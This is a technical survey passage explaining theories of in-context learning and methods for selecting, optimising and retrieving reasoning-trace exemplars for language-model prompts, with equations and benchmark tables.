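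Another, more direct objection to the Bayesian account is that language models may not update their probabilities as a Bayesian would. A Bayesian's probabilities may change with each new piece of evidence, but the average change expected beforehand must be zero, since any expected change should already be in the current figure. Statisticians call this the martingale property. Suppose the demonstrated procedure and the usual one are equally likely, and the next exemplar has a 60% chance of containing a certain phrase under the demonstrated procedure and a 20% chance under the usual one. The phrase will then appear 40% of the time and raise the probability of the demonstrated procedure to 75%. Otherwise the probability falls to 33.3%. The average is 0.4 × 75% + 0.6 × 33.3% = 50%, the same as before. According to *AutoElicit* (2024), other researchers found that language models violate the martingale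 property and concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. The Bayesian formula could still be a good approximation.

### Attention as a step of training

Gradient descent is the standard way to train a neural network. It measures the error on some examples and moves the parameters a little in the direction that reduces it fastest. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that an attention layer can produce the same output as one such step without changing its own parameters.

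Their exemplars contain numbers instead of words. Each exemplar consists of a vector $x_i$ and a number $y_i$, and the task is to find a vector $w$ such that $y = w \cdot x$. The squared error and its gradient are

$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i (w \cdot x_i - y_i)^2, \qquad \nabla L(w) = \sum_i (w \cdot x_i - y_i)\, x_i.$$

Starting from $w = 0$, the gradient is $-\sum_i y_i x_i$, so one step of size $\eta$ leads to $w_1 = \eta \sum_i y_i x_i$. The prediction for a new input $x_q$ is then

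$$w_1 \cdot x_q = \eta \sum_i y_i\, (x_i \cdot x_q).$$

An attention head, as in the previous section, outputs $\sum_i \alpha_i W v_i$. *Linear attention* drops the requirement that the weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1 and uses a plain dot product for each. If the head's parameters are set so that $\alpha_i = x_i \cdot x_q$ and $W v_i = \eta y_i$, the output becomes $\eta \sum_i y_i (x_i \cdot x_q)$, which equals the prediction after one step of gradient descent. (Von Oswald and colleagues average the error over the $N$ exemplars, which replaces $\eta$ with $\eta / N$.) The layer adds up the exemplars' answers, giving more weight to those whose inputs resemble the query.

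For example, take the rule $y = 2a + b$ for inputs $(a, b)$, and set $\eta = 1$:

| Exemplars | Query | Output of the layer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) → 2 and (0,1) → 1 | (1,1) | 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3 | 3 |
| (1,0) → 2 and (1,1) → 3 | (0,1) | 2 × 0 + 3 × 1 = 3 | 1 |

Either pair of exemplars is enough to determine the rule, but a single step recovers it only from the first pair. The inputs in the second pair overlap, so both answers increase the coefficient of $a$, and the step gives $w_1 = (5, 3)$ instead of $(2, 1)$. Many smaller steps would eventually recover the rule from the second pair too.

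The construction shows only that a layer could work this way, so von Oswald and colleagues trained single layers of linear attention on random problems of this type, mostly with ten exemplars of ten input numbers each. The trained layers made almost the same predictions as one step of gradient descent, even for inputs outside the training range. After a simple correction for scale, their parameters also matched the construction. A version that received each input and its answer as separate tokens used its first layer to combine them and its second to take the gradient step. The first layer's role fits the earlier finding that attention heads readily learn to copy.

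Deeper models did better than the corresponding number of plain gradient steps. Von Oswald and colleagues could match them with a variant of gradient descent that also corrects for overlap between the inputs. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) goes further and argues that trained transformers use a second-order method, which takes the curvature of the error into account as well as its slope. Newton's method is the classic example. In the failed case above, the curvature is the matrix $H = \sum_i x_i x_i^\top$, and one Newton step gives

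$$H^{-1} \sum_i y_i x_i = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} \begin{pmatrix} 5 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

which is the correct rule. So even for these small models, "gradient descent" may be the wrong name for what they learn to do.

### A change of weights that depends on the query

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, found a link between prompts and parameters that holds for ordinary attention too, and for any prompt. In a transformer, an attention layer passes its output to a small network whose first operation is to multiply it by a matrix $W$. Let $A(x)$ be the attention output for the query alone, $A(D, x)$ the output with exemplars, and $\delta = A(D, x) - A(x)$ the difference they make. The aim is to find a change $\Delta W$ that has the same effect as the exemplars when the prompt doesn't contain them:

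$$(W + \Delta W)\, A(x) = W A(D, x), \quad \text{so} \quad \Delta W\, A(x) = W \delta.$$

The smallest matrix that satisfies this is

$$\Delta W = \frac{(W\delta)\, A(x)^\top}{\lVert A(x) \rVert^2}.$$

Multiplying the matrix by $A(x)$ confirms this, since $A(x)^\top A(x)$ equals $\lVert A(x) \rVert^2$ and cancels, leaving $W\delta$. The matrix has rank one because it is a column times a row. A full transformer also adds each layer's input to its output, which requires adding a vector that resembles a steering vector. In a ten-layer transformer, the outputs with exemplars matched those with changed parameters to about one part in a million.

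It is tempting to conclude that the model fine-tunes itself as it reads. But $\Delta W$ contains $A(x)$ and $\delta$, and both depend on the query. Suppose $W$ is the identity matrix, $A(x) = (1, 0)$, and the exemplars turn this into $(1, 1)$. Then

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This change has no effect on a different query with $A(x') = (0, 1)$, regardless of what effect the exemplars would have had. If the model had stored what it learned from the exemplars, one change would work for every later question, as $\theta'$ does after fine-tuning. Here each query needs its own change, and computing it requires running the model with the exemplars first. In the regression example, however, $w_1$ is the same for every query, because the weights in linear attention don't have to sum to a fixed total.

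The identity also holds for an untrained model with random parameters, and for networks without attention. Dherin and colleagues show that adding the exemplars' tokens one at a time produces a series of changes that looks like gradient descent, but they point out that any series of additions can be written that way. Their better evidence comes from a comparison with real fine-tuning on linear regression. The implied changes and the actual ones pointed in similar directions and reduced the error at a similar rate.

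They also tried to compress the changes into a single fixed matrix, which they fitted to as many as 100 sample queries. In a one-layer model trained on linear regression, the matrix worked better on new queries as they used more samples. A fixed change can therefore approximate the effect of the exemplars in a simple case, but someone has to compute and store it, which the model doesn't do when it reads a prompt.

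### Objections from pretrained language models

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, found little support for the claim that models trained on ordinary text come to carry out gradient descent on their exemplars. They distinguish this from the claim that some transformer can do so, which the constructions prove.

One objection from Shen and colleagues is that the small regression models were trained only on sequences of inputs and answers from the type of problem they would later face, whereas language models learn from web pages and books. Shen and colleagues also compared the constructed parameters with real ones. The construction needs matrices in which more than 99.99% of the entries are zero, and those in LLaMA 7B are nowhere near that sparse. The objection about sparsity is weaker than it looks, since von Oswald and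 colleagues note that only certain products of the matrices have to match, so the matrices themselves can be much denser. The factor $\eta / N$ is harder to explain, because a model with fixed parameters would have to adjust it to the number of exemplars.

Another objection is that in-context learning is sensitive to the order of the examples, whereas gradient descent on a whole batch is not, because it adds up their contributions. Shen and colleagues measured this sensitivity by having LLaMA 7B classify news articles by topic with ten orders of the same eight exemplars, and concluded that the two are not equivalent. Order sensitivity rules out batch training as an exact description of in-context learning, but not every kind of training, because a method that updates after each example can also depend on order.

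In one comparison, in-context learning and actual fine-tuning on the same examples changed LLaMA 7B's output probabilities in different ways, and the differences varied with the dataset and the number of exemplars. This is probably the most relevant evidence for someone choosing between a prompt and fine-tuning. Even if part of the model does something like gradient descent when it reads the exemplars, the result is not what fine-tuning would have produced.

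### How pretraining determines the strategy

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, suggest that a model can learn different strategies and that its pretraining determines which one it uses. In one experiment, a small transformer is given a series of balls drawn from an urn and has to predict the next. Each urn contains a different mix of several types of ball. The model could memorise the urns used in training and infer which one the balls came from. Or it could generalise by counting the balls of each type so far and predicting the next draw from their proportions, which also works for new urns. Memorising corresponds to selecting a known task, as in Xie and colleagues' account, while generalising is closer to learning a new one.

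Models trained on few urns ended up memorising, and models trained on very many generalised. With an intermediate number, they generalised at first and switched to memorising later in training. Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. If $M$ stands for memorising, $G$ for generalising and $T$ for the number of training steps, the odds between the strategies are

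$$\log \frac{p(M)}{p(G)} = \gamma T^{1-\alpha} (L_G - L_M) - \log 2\,\bigl(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta}\bigr).$$

Here $L$ is a strategy's average loss on the training data and $K$ is its complexity, which they estimated by compressing the code and data needed to carry it out. (The constants $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ differ from those in the formula for exemplars and steering.) Memorising predicts the training data better but is more complex, because the model has to store every urn. The model therefore favours the simpler strategy early in training and switches to memorising as training continues. With more urns, memorising is more complex and the switch comes later.

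Wurgaft and colleagues fitted only three numbers, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, in each setting. Their mixture of the two strategies explained 97% of the variation in the transformers' predictions on linear regression, about as much on urns, and slightly less on a classification task. These are small models in settings where two strategies cover nearly everything, and a language model surely has more strategies. But the result helps to settle a dispute about terminology. The generalising strategy is Bayesian for a learner who expects new tasks of the same kind, though some researchers call it non-Bayesian because a perfect Bayesian who knew the training tasks would memorise them.

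In linear regression, the generalising strategy is *ridge regression*, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty on large coefficients. A Bayesian who expects small coefficients gets the same answer, and so does gradient descent on the penalised error if run long enough. Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026) prove a more general version of this link in *Context-Adaptive Inference*. If the error is squared, the final layer is linear and the features are fixed, then adapting a model's parameters to the context and routing information through a fixed model are both forms of ridge regression. In such cases, inference and training are two descriptions of the same result, so no test of the answers alone could distinguish them.

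Pretraining also affects how models respond when a prompt changes the task partway through. In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on linear and quadratic functions of two variables. They then tested the models with up to 20 linear exemplars, followed by up to 20 quadratic ones and a quadratic query. The error generally increased with the number of linear exemplars. Adding quadratic exemplars reduced the error, but each one helped less than the one before.

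Either account could explain this interference, since the linear exemplars are evidence for the wrong task and also bad training data for the right one. Neither alone explains why recovery depended on the order in which models were trained on the tasks. Models trained on linear functions first and quadratic ones second recovered fastest, while models trained on both in random order throughout recovered least. The fastest models did clearly worse when the prompt switched from quadratic to linear, so their fast recovery depended partly on which task came last in training. None of the models had seen a switch within a single sequence during training. A Bayesian would say that they had no hypothesis for it, and models trained on varied real text might do better.

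### Predictions about number, order and correctness

The accounts lead to different expectations about how to write a prompt:

| | Exemplars as evidence | Exemplars as training data |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Accuracy rises until the task is clear, then levels off | Error falls as the exemplars cover more of the problem; near-duplicates add little |
| Order | No effect if exemplars are independent evidence; some effect if the model reads them as one document | No effect for a step on the whole batch; some effect if the model updates after each exemplar |
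| Correctness | A wrong answer does little harm if the exemplar still identifies the task | A wrong answer changes the rule directly |
| A task absent from pretraining | Fails | Can work, if the layers can fit that kind of rule |

On Wurgaft and colleagues' account, which column applies depends on how varied the pretraining tasks were and how long training lasted.

The number and order of exemplars don't separate the two accounts very well, because more exemplars usually help under both and the simplest version of each wrongly implies that order is irrelevant. The correctness of the exemplars separates them better. In the regression example, changing the first exemplar from (1,0) → 2 to (1,0) → 5 would change the layer's answer from 3 to 6. Yet in earlier research that Rød and colleagues review, random labels often reduced accuracy only modestly on classification and multiple-choice tasks,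 which suggests that the exemplars mainly identified the task. Larger models, however, start to follow switched labels, according to work that Dherin and colleagues cite, and Llama 3.1 8B did so in Bigelow and colleagues' sentiment task. Selection alone therefore can't explain learning from a prompt, at least when the new rule is as simple as a relabelling.

For reasoning traces, the evidence leans towards selection. Most of the gain in Kojima and colleagues' experiments came from "Let's think step by step", which can't serve as training data because it contains no worked problem. The gradient account also doesn't explain why correct traces from the same kind of problem lower a model's accuracy in some of the tests described in a later section.

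## Collecting and improving reasoning traces

Developers can't work out which exemplars to write from either account of in-context learning, so in practice they search for them. They usually start with questions whose answers are known. A model generates reasoning traces for these questions, and software selects, combines or rewrites the traces to raise the accuracy of the model that will be prompted with them. The result may be a set of optimised traces, or a page of advice that is drawn from them but contains no worked examples.

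### The objective

Farhat, Desmond and Kyrillidis (2026), in *Decoupling Memory from Context*, state the problem in a general form. Let $f$ be the frozen model, $c$ the text that goes into the prompt along with each question, and $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_n, y_n)$ the training questions with their answers. The aim is to find the text with the lowest average loss:

$$L_D(c) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f(c, x_i), y_i)\bigr], \qquad c^* \in \arg\min_c L_D(c).$$

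The expectation averages over the randomness in the model's output. If the loss $\ell$ is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, $L_D(c)$ is the share of training questions that the model gets wrong. The text $c$ can hold exemplars, instructions, advice or any mixture of these. Fine-tuning minimises the same kind of average by changing the model's parameters instead of $c$.

Fine-tuning can follow a gradient because parameters are numbers that can be changed by small amounts. A prompt consists of whole tokens, and there is no word one per cent of the way from "add" to "subtract". Someone who has the parameters can compute a gradient for the vectors that represent the tokens, but a step along it usually ends at a vector that matches no token. Customers of a commercial model often can't compute this gradient, since they see only the text the model returns. Trying every option is also infeasible,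 because a store of just 75 exemplars has $2^{75}$ subsets, roughly $4 \times 10^{22}$, even ignoring order.

Practical methods therefore either test a limited pool of candidate texts and keep the best, or ask a language model to edit the current text after seeing how it performed:

$$c_{t+1} = c_t \odot \Delta c_t.$$

Here $\Delta c_t$ is the proposed edit and $\odot$ applies it. Farhat and colleagues point out that the edit is not guaranteed to lower the loss, although the update resembles a step of gradient descent.

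A low training loss also doesn't guarantee good performance on new questions. If $c$ lists every training question with its answer, the model can score almost perfectly by copying the answers, without learning anything that helps with a new question. Every method below needs some protection against milder forms of this overfitting, and a fair test needs questions that the search never used.

### Keeping traces that reach the right answer

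The simplest method has the model answer the training questions and discards every trace that ends in a wrong answer. Researchers first used this filter to make training data. Agarwal and colleagues applied it to long prompts in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024) and called it Reinforced ICL (in-context learning). Nobody has to write traces by hand, and a model's own traces have some advantages over borrowed ones, which the next section discusses. An earlier method, Auto-CoT (2023), also used model-written traces and, as Chung and colleagues describe it, sorted the questions into clusters to get a varied set of exemplars.

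Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Few to Many*, measured what the filter contributes. They used 16 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult puzzles about logic, language and counting, with 75 labelled questions for each task. The average accuracy of two Google models was as follows:

| Exemplars in the prompt | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| All questions with answers, no traces | 74.2% | 67.8% |
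| All questions with traces, right or wrong | 74.1% | 70.3% |
| Only questions with correct traces | 79.6% | 80.3% |

For the larger model, unfiltered traces were on average no better than no traces, and the whole gain came from discarding the wrong ones. Results varied widely between tasks, though. When Gemini 1.5 Pro had to track seven objects through a series of swaps, it scored 76.0% with plain answers and only 62.3% with filtered traces.

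A correct answer doesn't prove that the reasoning was sound. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 40% of questions, gets all of those right, and guesses on the rest. With four options per question, lucky guesses make up 15% of all traces. A filter that keeps only traces with correct answers would pass 55% of all traces, and more than a quarter of those would contain bad reasoning. With two options, that share rises to 43%. When the answer is a three-digit number, it is close to zero, so the filter is much safer for arithmetic than for multiple choice.

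The filter also removes every question that the model can't solve, which leaves exemplars only for the easier part of the task. Giving the model the correct answer and asking it to write the reasoning would keep the hard questions. Wan and colleagues tried this with Gemini 1.5 Pro and got 78.7%, slightly less than with the filter. A model that has been given the answer can write reasoning that only appears to lead to it.

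### Using the best exemplars to write better ones

Filtering treats all correct traces alike, but Wan and colleagues found that a few of them provide most of the benefit. They ran Gemini 1.5 Pro with many random subsets of the exemplars, fitted a statistical model that predicts accuracy from the subset, and used it to rank the exemplars by influence. In a task about geometric shapes, Gemini was at least as accurate with roughly the ten best exemplars as with the thirty worst. In a task about ambiguous pronouns, it was nearly as accurate with fewer than 20 well-chosen exemplars as with all 42.

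Their method, BRIDGE, alternates between selecting exemplars and rewriting them:

1. The model answers the training questions without exemplars, and software keeps the correct traces as a pool.
2. Software puts a subset of the pool in the prompt and measures accuracy on a set of validation questions. It uses the results so far to choose the next subset, tests 32 subsets in all, and keeps the best.
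3. With the best subset in the prompt, the model answers all the training questions again. The new correct traces replace the old pool.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat.

The search in step 2 is *Bayesian optimisation*. The statistical model gives a predicted score for each untested subset $e$ along with a margin of uncertainty, and software picks the subset with the highest expected improvement over the best score so far:

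$$\text{EI}(e) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(0,\; h(e) - h_{\text{best}})\bigr].$$

A subset can rank high because its predicted score $h(e)$ is good or because the prediction is very uncertain, so the search explores as well as exploiting what it has found.

Average accuracy on the 16 tasks changed like this:

| Stage | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Mistral NeMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered traces only | 79.6% | 88.5% | 60.3% |
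| First selection | 82.1% | 89.2% | 66.1% |
| First rewriting | 84.6% | 91.3% | 61.0% |
| Second selection | 85.8% | 92.0% | 67.6% |
| Second rewriting | 87.1% | 92.2% | 59.2% |
| Third selection | 86.3% | 91.0% | 70.1% |

Rewriting without selection brought Gemini 1.5 Pro to only 82.4%, so both steps matter. Mistral NeMo, a small model with 12 billion parameters, got worse whenever rewriting filled its prompt with many exemplars again. But the individual exemplars were probably better after rewriting, because the selections from them kept improving.

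Overfitting is a danger here because Wan and colleagues used the same 75 questions for writing traces and for validation. If a subset's true accuracy is 80%, a test on 75 questions has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. If all 32 subsets were equally good and their errors independent, the highest-scoring one would look nine or ten points better than it is. BRIDGE therefore also rewards small subsets, with a weight that varies at random from step to step. Small subsets reduce overfitting and make the model less likely to copy a solution from its prompt in step 3. The accuracies in the table come from separate test questions, so they don't have this bias.

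Wan and colleagues also compared BRIDGE with fine-tuning on BIRD, a benchmark in which a model turns plain-language questions into database queries. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 60.1% with a strong few-shot prompt, and BRIDGE raised this to 62.0%. Fine-tuning the same model with low-rank adapters gave 58.2% with 256 examples, 61.3% with 4,096 and 63.8% with all 9,428. BRIDGE used about as many examples as the smallest training run, so its advantage over fine-tuning was greatest when labelled data was scarce.

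### Short lessons instead of full traces

Full traces take up a lot of the context window. A reasoning model can easily write 16,000 tokens about a single competition problem, and a window of 131,000 tokens holds only eight traces of that length. Some providers also show customers only a summary of the reasoning trace, which may leave out the steps that led to the answer. One way around both problems is to store the lesson from each trace instead of the trace itself.

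*Metacognitive Reuse* (Didolkar, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) collects such lessons in a *behaviour handbook*. A model solves a problem, criticises its own solution, and turns the criticism into short, named instructions. For example, the instruction under "systematic_counting" is to count possibilities digit by digit without overlap, which prevents missed and double-counted cases. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, an open reasoning model, wrote 785 entries from 1,000 problems in MATH, a set of competition problems, and another 1,457 from 60 problems in the AIME, a hard American school competition.

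Didolkar and colleagues tried the handbook in three settings. In the first, the model receives relevant entries together with a new question. For MATH, software picks entries on the same topic, and for the AIME it retrieves the 40 entries whose embeddings are closest to the question. This reduced reasoning tokens by up to 46%, with accuracy about the same or better. That figure covers only the model's output. The entries lengthen the input, but providers usually charge less for input tokens and can process a stored text once and reuse the result.

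In the second setting, the model retries the same problem, guided by entries from its own earlier attempts. On the 2024 AIME, accuracy was up to 10% higher with these entries than when the model revised its first solution, but the model also wrote more tokens with them. The comparison is a little uneven because the entries came from 16 attempts at each problem and the revision from only one.

The third setting trains the handbook's content into a student model's parameters. A teacher model solves problems with the handbook entries in its prompt, and the student trains on the resulting traces without seeing the entries. These students did better than students trained on ordinary traces from the same teacher. The guided traces were correct only slightly more often than the ordinary ones (44.4% compared with 42.7%), so correctness can't explain much of the difference.

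The handbook for MATH used every trace, right or wrong. The model had to judge whether its own solution was correct, so a confident mistake could become a rule. The entries also go into the prompt before the model starts to reason, and it can't look up another one if it gets stuck halfway.

### Comparing attempts in words

Checking lessons against known answers gives some protection against false rules. Cai, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization*, do this by imitating GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning. In ordinary GRPO, the model makes a group of attempts at one problem, and each attempt gets a reward $r_i$. The *advantage* of an attempt measures how it compares with the rest of its group:

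$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}.$$

If a right attempt earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and two of five attempts are right, the mean reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.49. Each right attempt then has an advantage of +1.22, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.82. Training uses these advantages to adjust the parameters.

The training-free version replaces the number with a written comparison and leaves the parameters alone. It starts with an empty list of lessons:

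1. The model attempts each training problem five times, with the current lessons in its prompt.
2. Software checks the answers. It skips any problem where all the attempts were right or all were wrong, because there is nothing to compare.
3. The model summarises each remaining attempt step by step. Then it reads the five summaries together with the correct answer, explains why some attempts succeeded and others failed, and proposes lessons to add, change or delete.
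4. The model combines the proposals from all the problems into a new list. Each lesson should be general and no longer than 32 words.
5. The process repeats with the new list.

Cai and colleagues ran three rounds on 100 problems with DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, a model with 671 billion parameters, and ended up with 48 lessons. One of them says to check that the solution to a geometry problem lies on the line segment in question and not on its extension. The process took six hours and cost about $18. They then tested the model on the AIME, running each problem 32 times, and set the results beside those of smaller models that other groups had trained. All the models could run code:

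| Model | Method | Cost of learning | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | None | None | 29.6% | 23.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning (ReTool) | about $10,000 | 67.0% | 49.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (AFM) | about $10,000 | 66.7% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, long reasoning off | None | None | 29.1% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, long reasoning off | Lessons in the prompt | about $4 | 33.5% | 25.4% |
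| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | None | None | 80.0% | 67.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | Lessons in the prompt | about $18 | 82.7% | 73.3% |

Cai and colleagues emphasise that spending $18 on lessons for a DeepSeek model gave better results than spending $10,000 on training smaller models. Most of that lead comes from DeepSeek's much larger size, since it was already ahead of the trained models without any lessons. Among the models with 32 billion parameters, lessons added 4.4 and 5.9 points, whereas training with ReTool added 37.4 and 26.2. *PRIME* (2026) found a similar trade-off with a library of experience for agents that deal with users. GRPO training produced larger gains but took five to six times as many GPU-hours.

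The result is still useful for someone who can't train the best available model, but longer prompts make the model more expensive to run. Cai and colleagues estimate a running cost of about $0.02 per problem for the DeepSeek model with lessons and $0.005 for the model trained with ReTool, if its hardware is always busy. At those rates the trained model becomes cheaper overall after roughly 670,000 problems.

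Comparing attempts seems to make the lessons more useful. When the DeepSeek model wrote the same number of lessons without attempting any problems, it scored 67.3% on the 2025 AIME, no better than with no lessons. It scored 69.3% with one attempt per problem, and 68.9% with five attempts but no answer key. These differences are small, since an AIME has 30 problems and even the full gain of 5.4 points corresponds to fewer than two of them. On a web search test with 51 questions, lessons lowered the score of another model, QwQ-32B, from 27.5% to 25.5%, a difference of only one question.

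It is also hard to tell whether a given lesson caused a given success. Cai and colleagues show a geometry problem about two rectangles that the model got right with lessons but wrong without them, because it had drawn one rectangle on the wrong side of a line. None of the lessons they credit mentions this error, so the model might have avoided it on a second try anyway. *Let the Agent Search* (2026) uses a stricter variant that adds each candidate lesson to the library, measures accuracy on validation questions, and keeps only the candidates that raise accuracy most. This brings back the risk of overfitting to the validation set, but at least every lesson kept has some measured benefit.

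A list of lessons can also outgrow the context window. If each of $N$ problems adds at most $B$ tokens, the list can reach $NB$ tokens, and the model has to read all of them with every later question. Retrieving at most $K$ lessons per question limits this to $KB$, however large the store becomes. Farhat and colleagues tested both designs on financial reasoning with Claude Haiku 4.5. They had to cap the list at 80,000 tokens for ACE, a method that puts the whole list in the prompt, and accuracy levelled off or fell as the list approached the cap. On one of the two tasks, ACE reached 85% accuracy and their retrieval method reached 81%, but building the lessons took 131 million tokens with ACE and 20 million with retrieval.

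### Patterns of reasoning found by tree search

In *Beyond Examples*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2024) remove the mathematical content of the lessons too and keep only the order of the steps. The version published in 2026 calls the method ThoughtICR. They define five moves: analyse the whole problem, take a single step, reason through to the end, split the problem into parts, and review and correct. A *thought card* is a sequence of these moves, such as analysis, then one step, then reasoning to the end.

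To find good sequences, they run a tree search on 200 sample problems. Each branch of the tree is a move together with the text that the model wrote for it. Starting from the problem, the search repeatedly follows the branch $s$ with the highest value of

$$\text{UCT}(s) = Q(s) + w \sqrt{\frac{\ln N(p)}{N(s)}},$$

where $Q(s)$ is the reward estimate for the branch, $N(s)$ counts the visits to it, $N(p)$ counts the visits to its parent, and $w$ is a constant. The square root is large for branches that the search has neglected. The reward of a finished path depends on how well repeated attempts agree on the answer, so the search needs no answer key. The drawback is that an error the model makes consistently earns a high reward.

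For each problem, the search then selects the path with the best balance of reward $R$ and number of moves $C$:

$$\text{score} = 0.95\,R - 0.05\,C.$$

A path with three moves and a reward of 0.9 scores 0.705, slightly higher than a path with five moves and a perfect reward, which scores 0.700. Paths with the same sequence of moves form one card. For a new question, software counts the conditions in the question and picks the five cards whose problems had the closest number of conditions. The model follows these cards, and a grader and a majority vote choose among the solutions.

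Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.6% on MATH with this method and 68.6% with ordinary exemplars. GPT-4o, a much larger model, scored 77.2% with a majority vote over four attempts. On AMC, another set of competition problems, the small model beat GPT-4o by 62.5% to 57.5%, a margin of only two problems out of 40.

Part of the gain comes from choosing among several solutions. On four benchmarks, Llama 3 8B averaged 60.4% with ordinary exemplars, 66.1% with a majority vote over four attempts, and 75.6% with the full method. When Wu and colleagues replaced the cards with random sequences of moves, the average was 65.2%, about the same as with voting alone. When they kept the cards but picked a solution at random, the average was 70.8%, so the sequences found by the search seem to help. But these are old, small models. Current reasoning models already split problems up and check their work without instructions,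 so they may have less to gain.

### Training a small model to write the guidance

In *Beyond Experience Retrieval*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) use a small model called SEAM, with 0.6 billion parameters, instead of stored traces or lessons. SEAM reads each new question and writes an analysis, some advice and a plan. A larger frozen model then solves the question with this text in its prompt.

Training the model that writes the guidance gets around the lack of gradients. The guidance still consists of discrete tokens, but the model's parameters are continuous, so ordinary GRPO can train them. For each of 5,000 problems, SEAM writes several versions of the guidance, and the frozen model tries to solve the problem with each. A version earns a reward when the frozen model answers correctly and the guidance contains all its required parts. SEAM thus learns what helps that particular model, whereas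 retrieval by similarity finds lessons that resemble the question but may not help.

With Qwen3-4B as the frozen model, the results were:

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH (500 problems) | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B alone | 40.7% | 38.0% | 78.4% | 93.2% |
| Qwen3-4B trained with GRPO | 47.3% | 44.0% | 75.6% | 92.3% |
| Frozen Qwen3-4B with SEAM | 50.4% | 46.0% | 81.8% | 95.8% |

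Surprisingly, guidance from a tiny model beats training the solver itself. The comparison may overstate SEAM's advantage, since GRPO made Qwen3-4B worse on the two easier sets, which suggests the training run was not well tuned. With an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 as the frozen model, SEAM and GRPO scored nearly the same on MATH, GSM8K and the 2024 AIME, and SEAM was about three points ahead on the 2025 AIME. Training took 53 GPU-hours for SEAM and 104 for GRPO. With an untrained SEAM, accuracy on the 2025 AIME was about the same as for the frozen model without guidance, so the prompt format alone didn't help.

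Li and colleagues intend the plan to show a procedure without revealing the answer, but the reward doesn't enforce this. If SEAM solved an easy problem itself and wrote the answer into the plan, it would get the same reward as it would for giving good advice.

SEAM also works better with the solver it was trained for. The version trained for Qwen3-4B raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy on the 2025 AIME by a relative 27.9%, compared with 44.8% for a version trained for the DeepSeek model itself. Written lessons may transfer more easily. In *FLEX* (2025), a library of lessons from Claude Sonnet 4 improved DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus by 6.7 points on the same exam, as much as a library from that model's own attempts, though 6.7 points is only two problems out of 30.

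## Choosing how many exemplars to show, which ones and in what order

A collection of worked examples usually contains more exemplars than a prompt needs, so the prompt writer has to choose how many to include, which ones, and in what order. For classification, it is fairly well established that more exemplars help, that those similar to the input help most, and that order hardly matters once there are many. Chung and colleagues, who ran the main study of prompts with many worked solutions, found that none of these patterns holds reliably for reasoning.

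### Retrieval by similarity

An embedding model turns a text into a vector in such a way that texts with similar content get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity between a new question $q$ and a stored question $e$ is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

$$\cos(q, e) = \frac{q \cdot e}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert e \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Software embeds all the stored exemplars once, embeds each new question as it arrives, and prompts the model with the $k$ exemplars that have the highest cosine similarity to the question.

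Take the question from the first section about the baker who fills 5 trays with 12 rolls, burns nine and packs the rest in bags of 3. Suppose its vector is (2, 1, 2). (These vectors are made up, and real ones have hundreds or thousands of entries.)

| Stored question | Vector | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| A baker sells 40 rolls at 2 euros each. How much does the baker earn? | (2, 2, 1) | 8 / (3 × 3) = 0.89 |
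| Six classes of 20 pupils go on a trip. Eight pupils are ill, and the rest form groups of 4. How many groups are there? | (0, 3, 4) | 11 / (3 × 5) = 0.73 |
| How many days are there between 3 May and 20 June? | (1, 2, −2) | 0 / (3 × 3) = 0 |

With $k = 1$, retrieval picks the problem about the other baker, which takes a single multiplication. The school trip problem takes the same three operations as the new question, in the same order, but it ranks second because it is about a different topic.

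### Retrievers trained on usefulness

Rubin, Herzig and Berant (2021), in *Learning To Retrieve Prompts for In-Context Learning*, replaced resemblance with a direct measure of whether an exemplar helps. Their retriever, EPR, learns from questions with known answers:

1. For a training question $x$ with answer $y$, a word-matching search called BM25 finds 50 candidate exemplars whose answers resemble $y$.
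2. A language model reads each candidate $e$ together with $x$, and its probability for the right answer becomes the candidate's score, $s(e) = p(y \mid e, x)$.
3. The five best candidates count as good exemplars for $x$ and the five worst as bad ones.
4. Two small networks learn to embed questions and exemplars so that the inner product, $\text{sim}(x, e)$, is high for good pairs and low for bad ones.

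With $e^+$ for a good exemplar and $e^-_j$ for the others in a training batch, step 4 minimises

$$L = -\log \frac{\exp \text{sim}(x, e^+)}{\exp \text{sim}(x, e^+) + \sum_j \exp \text{sim}(x, e^-_j)}.$$

The known answer is only necessary during training. Afterwards, retrieval is as fast as with ordinary embeddings.

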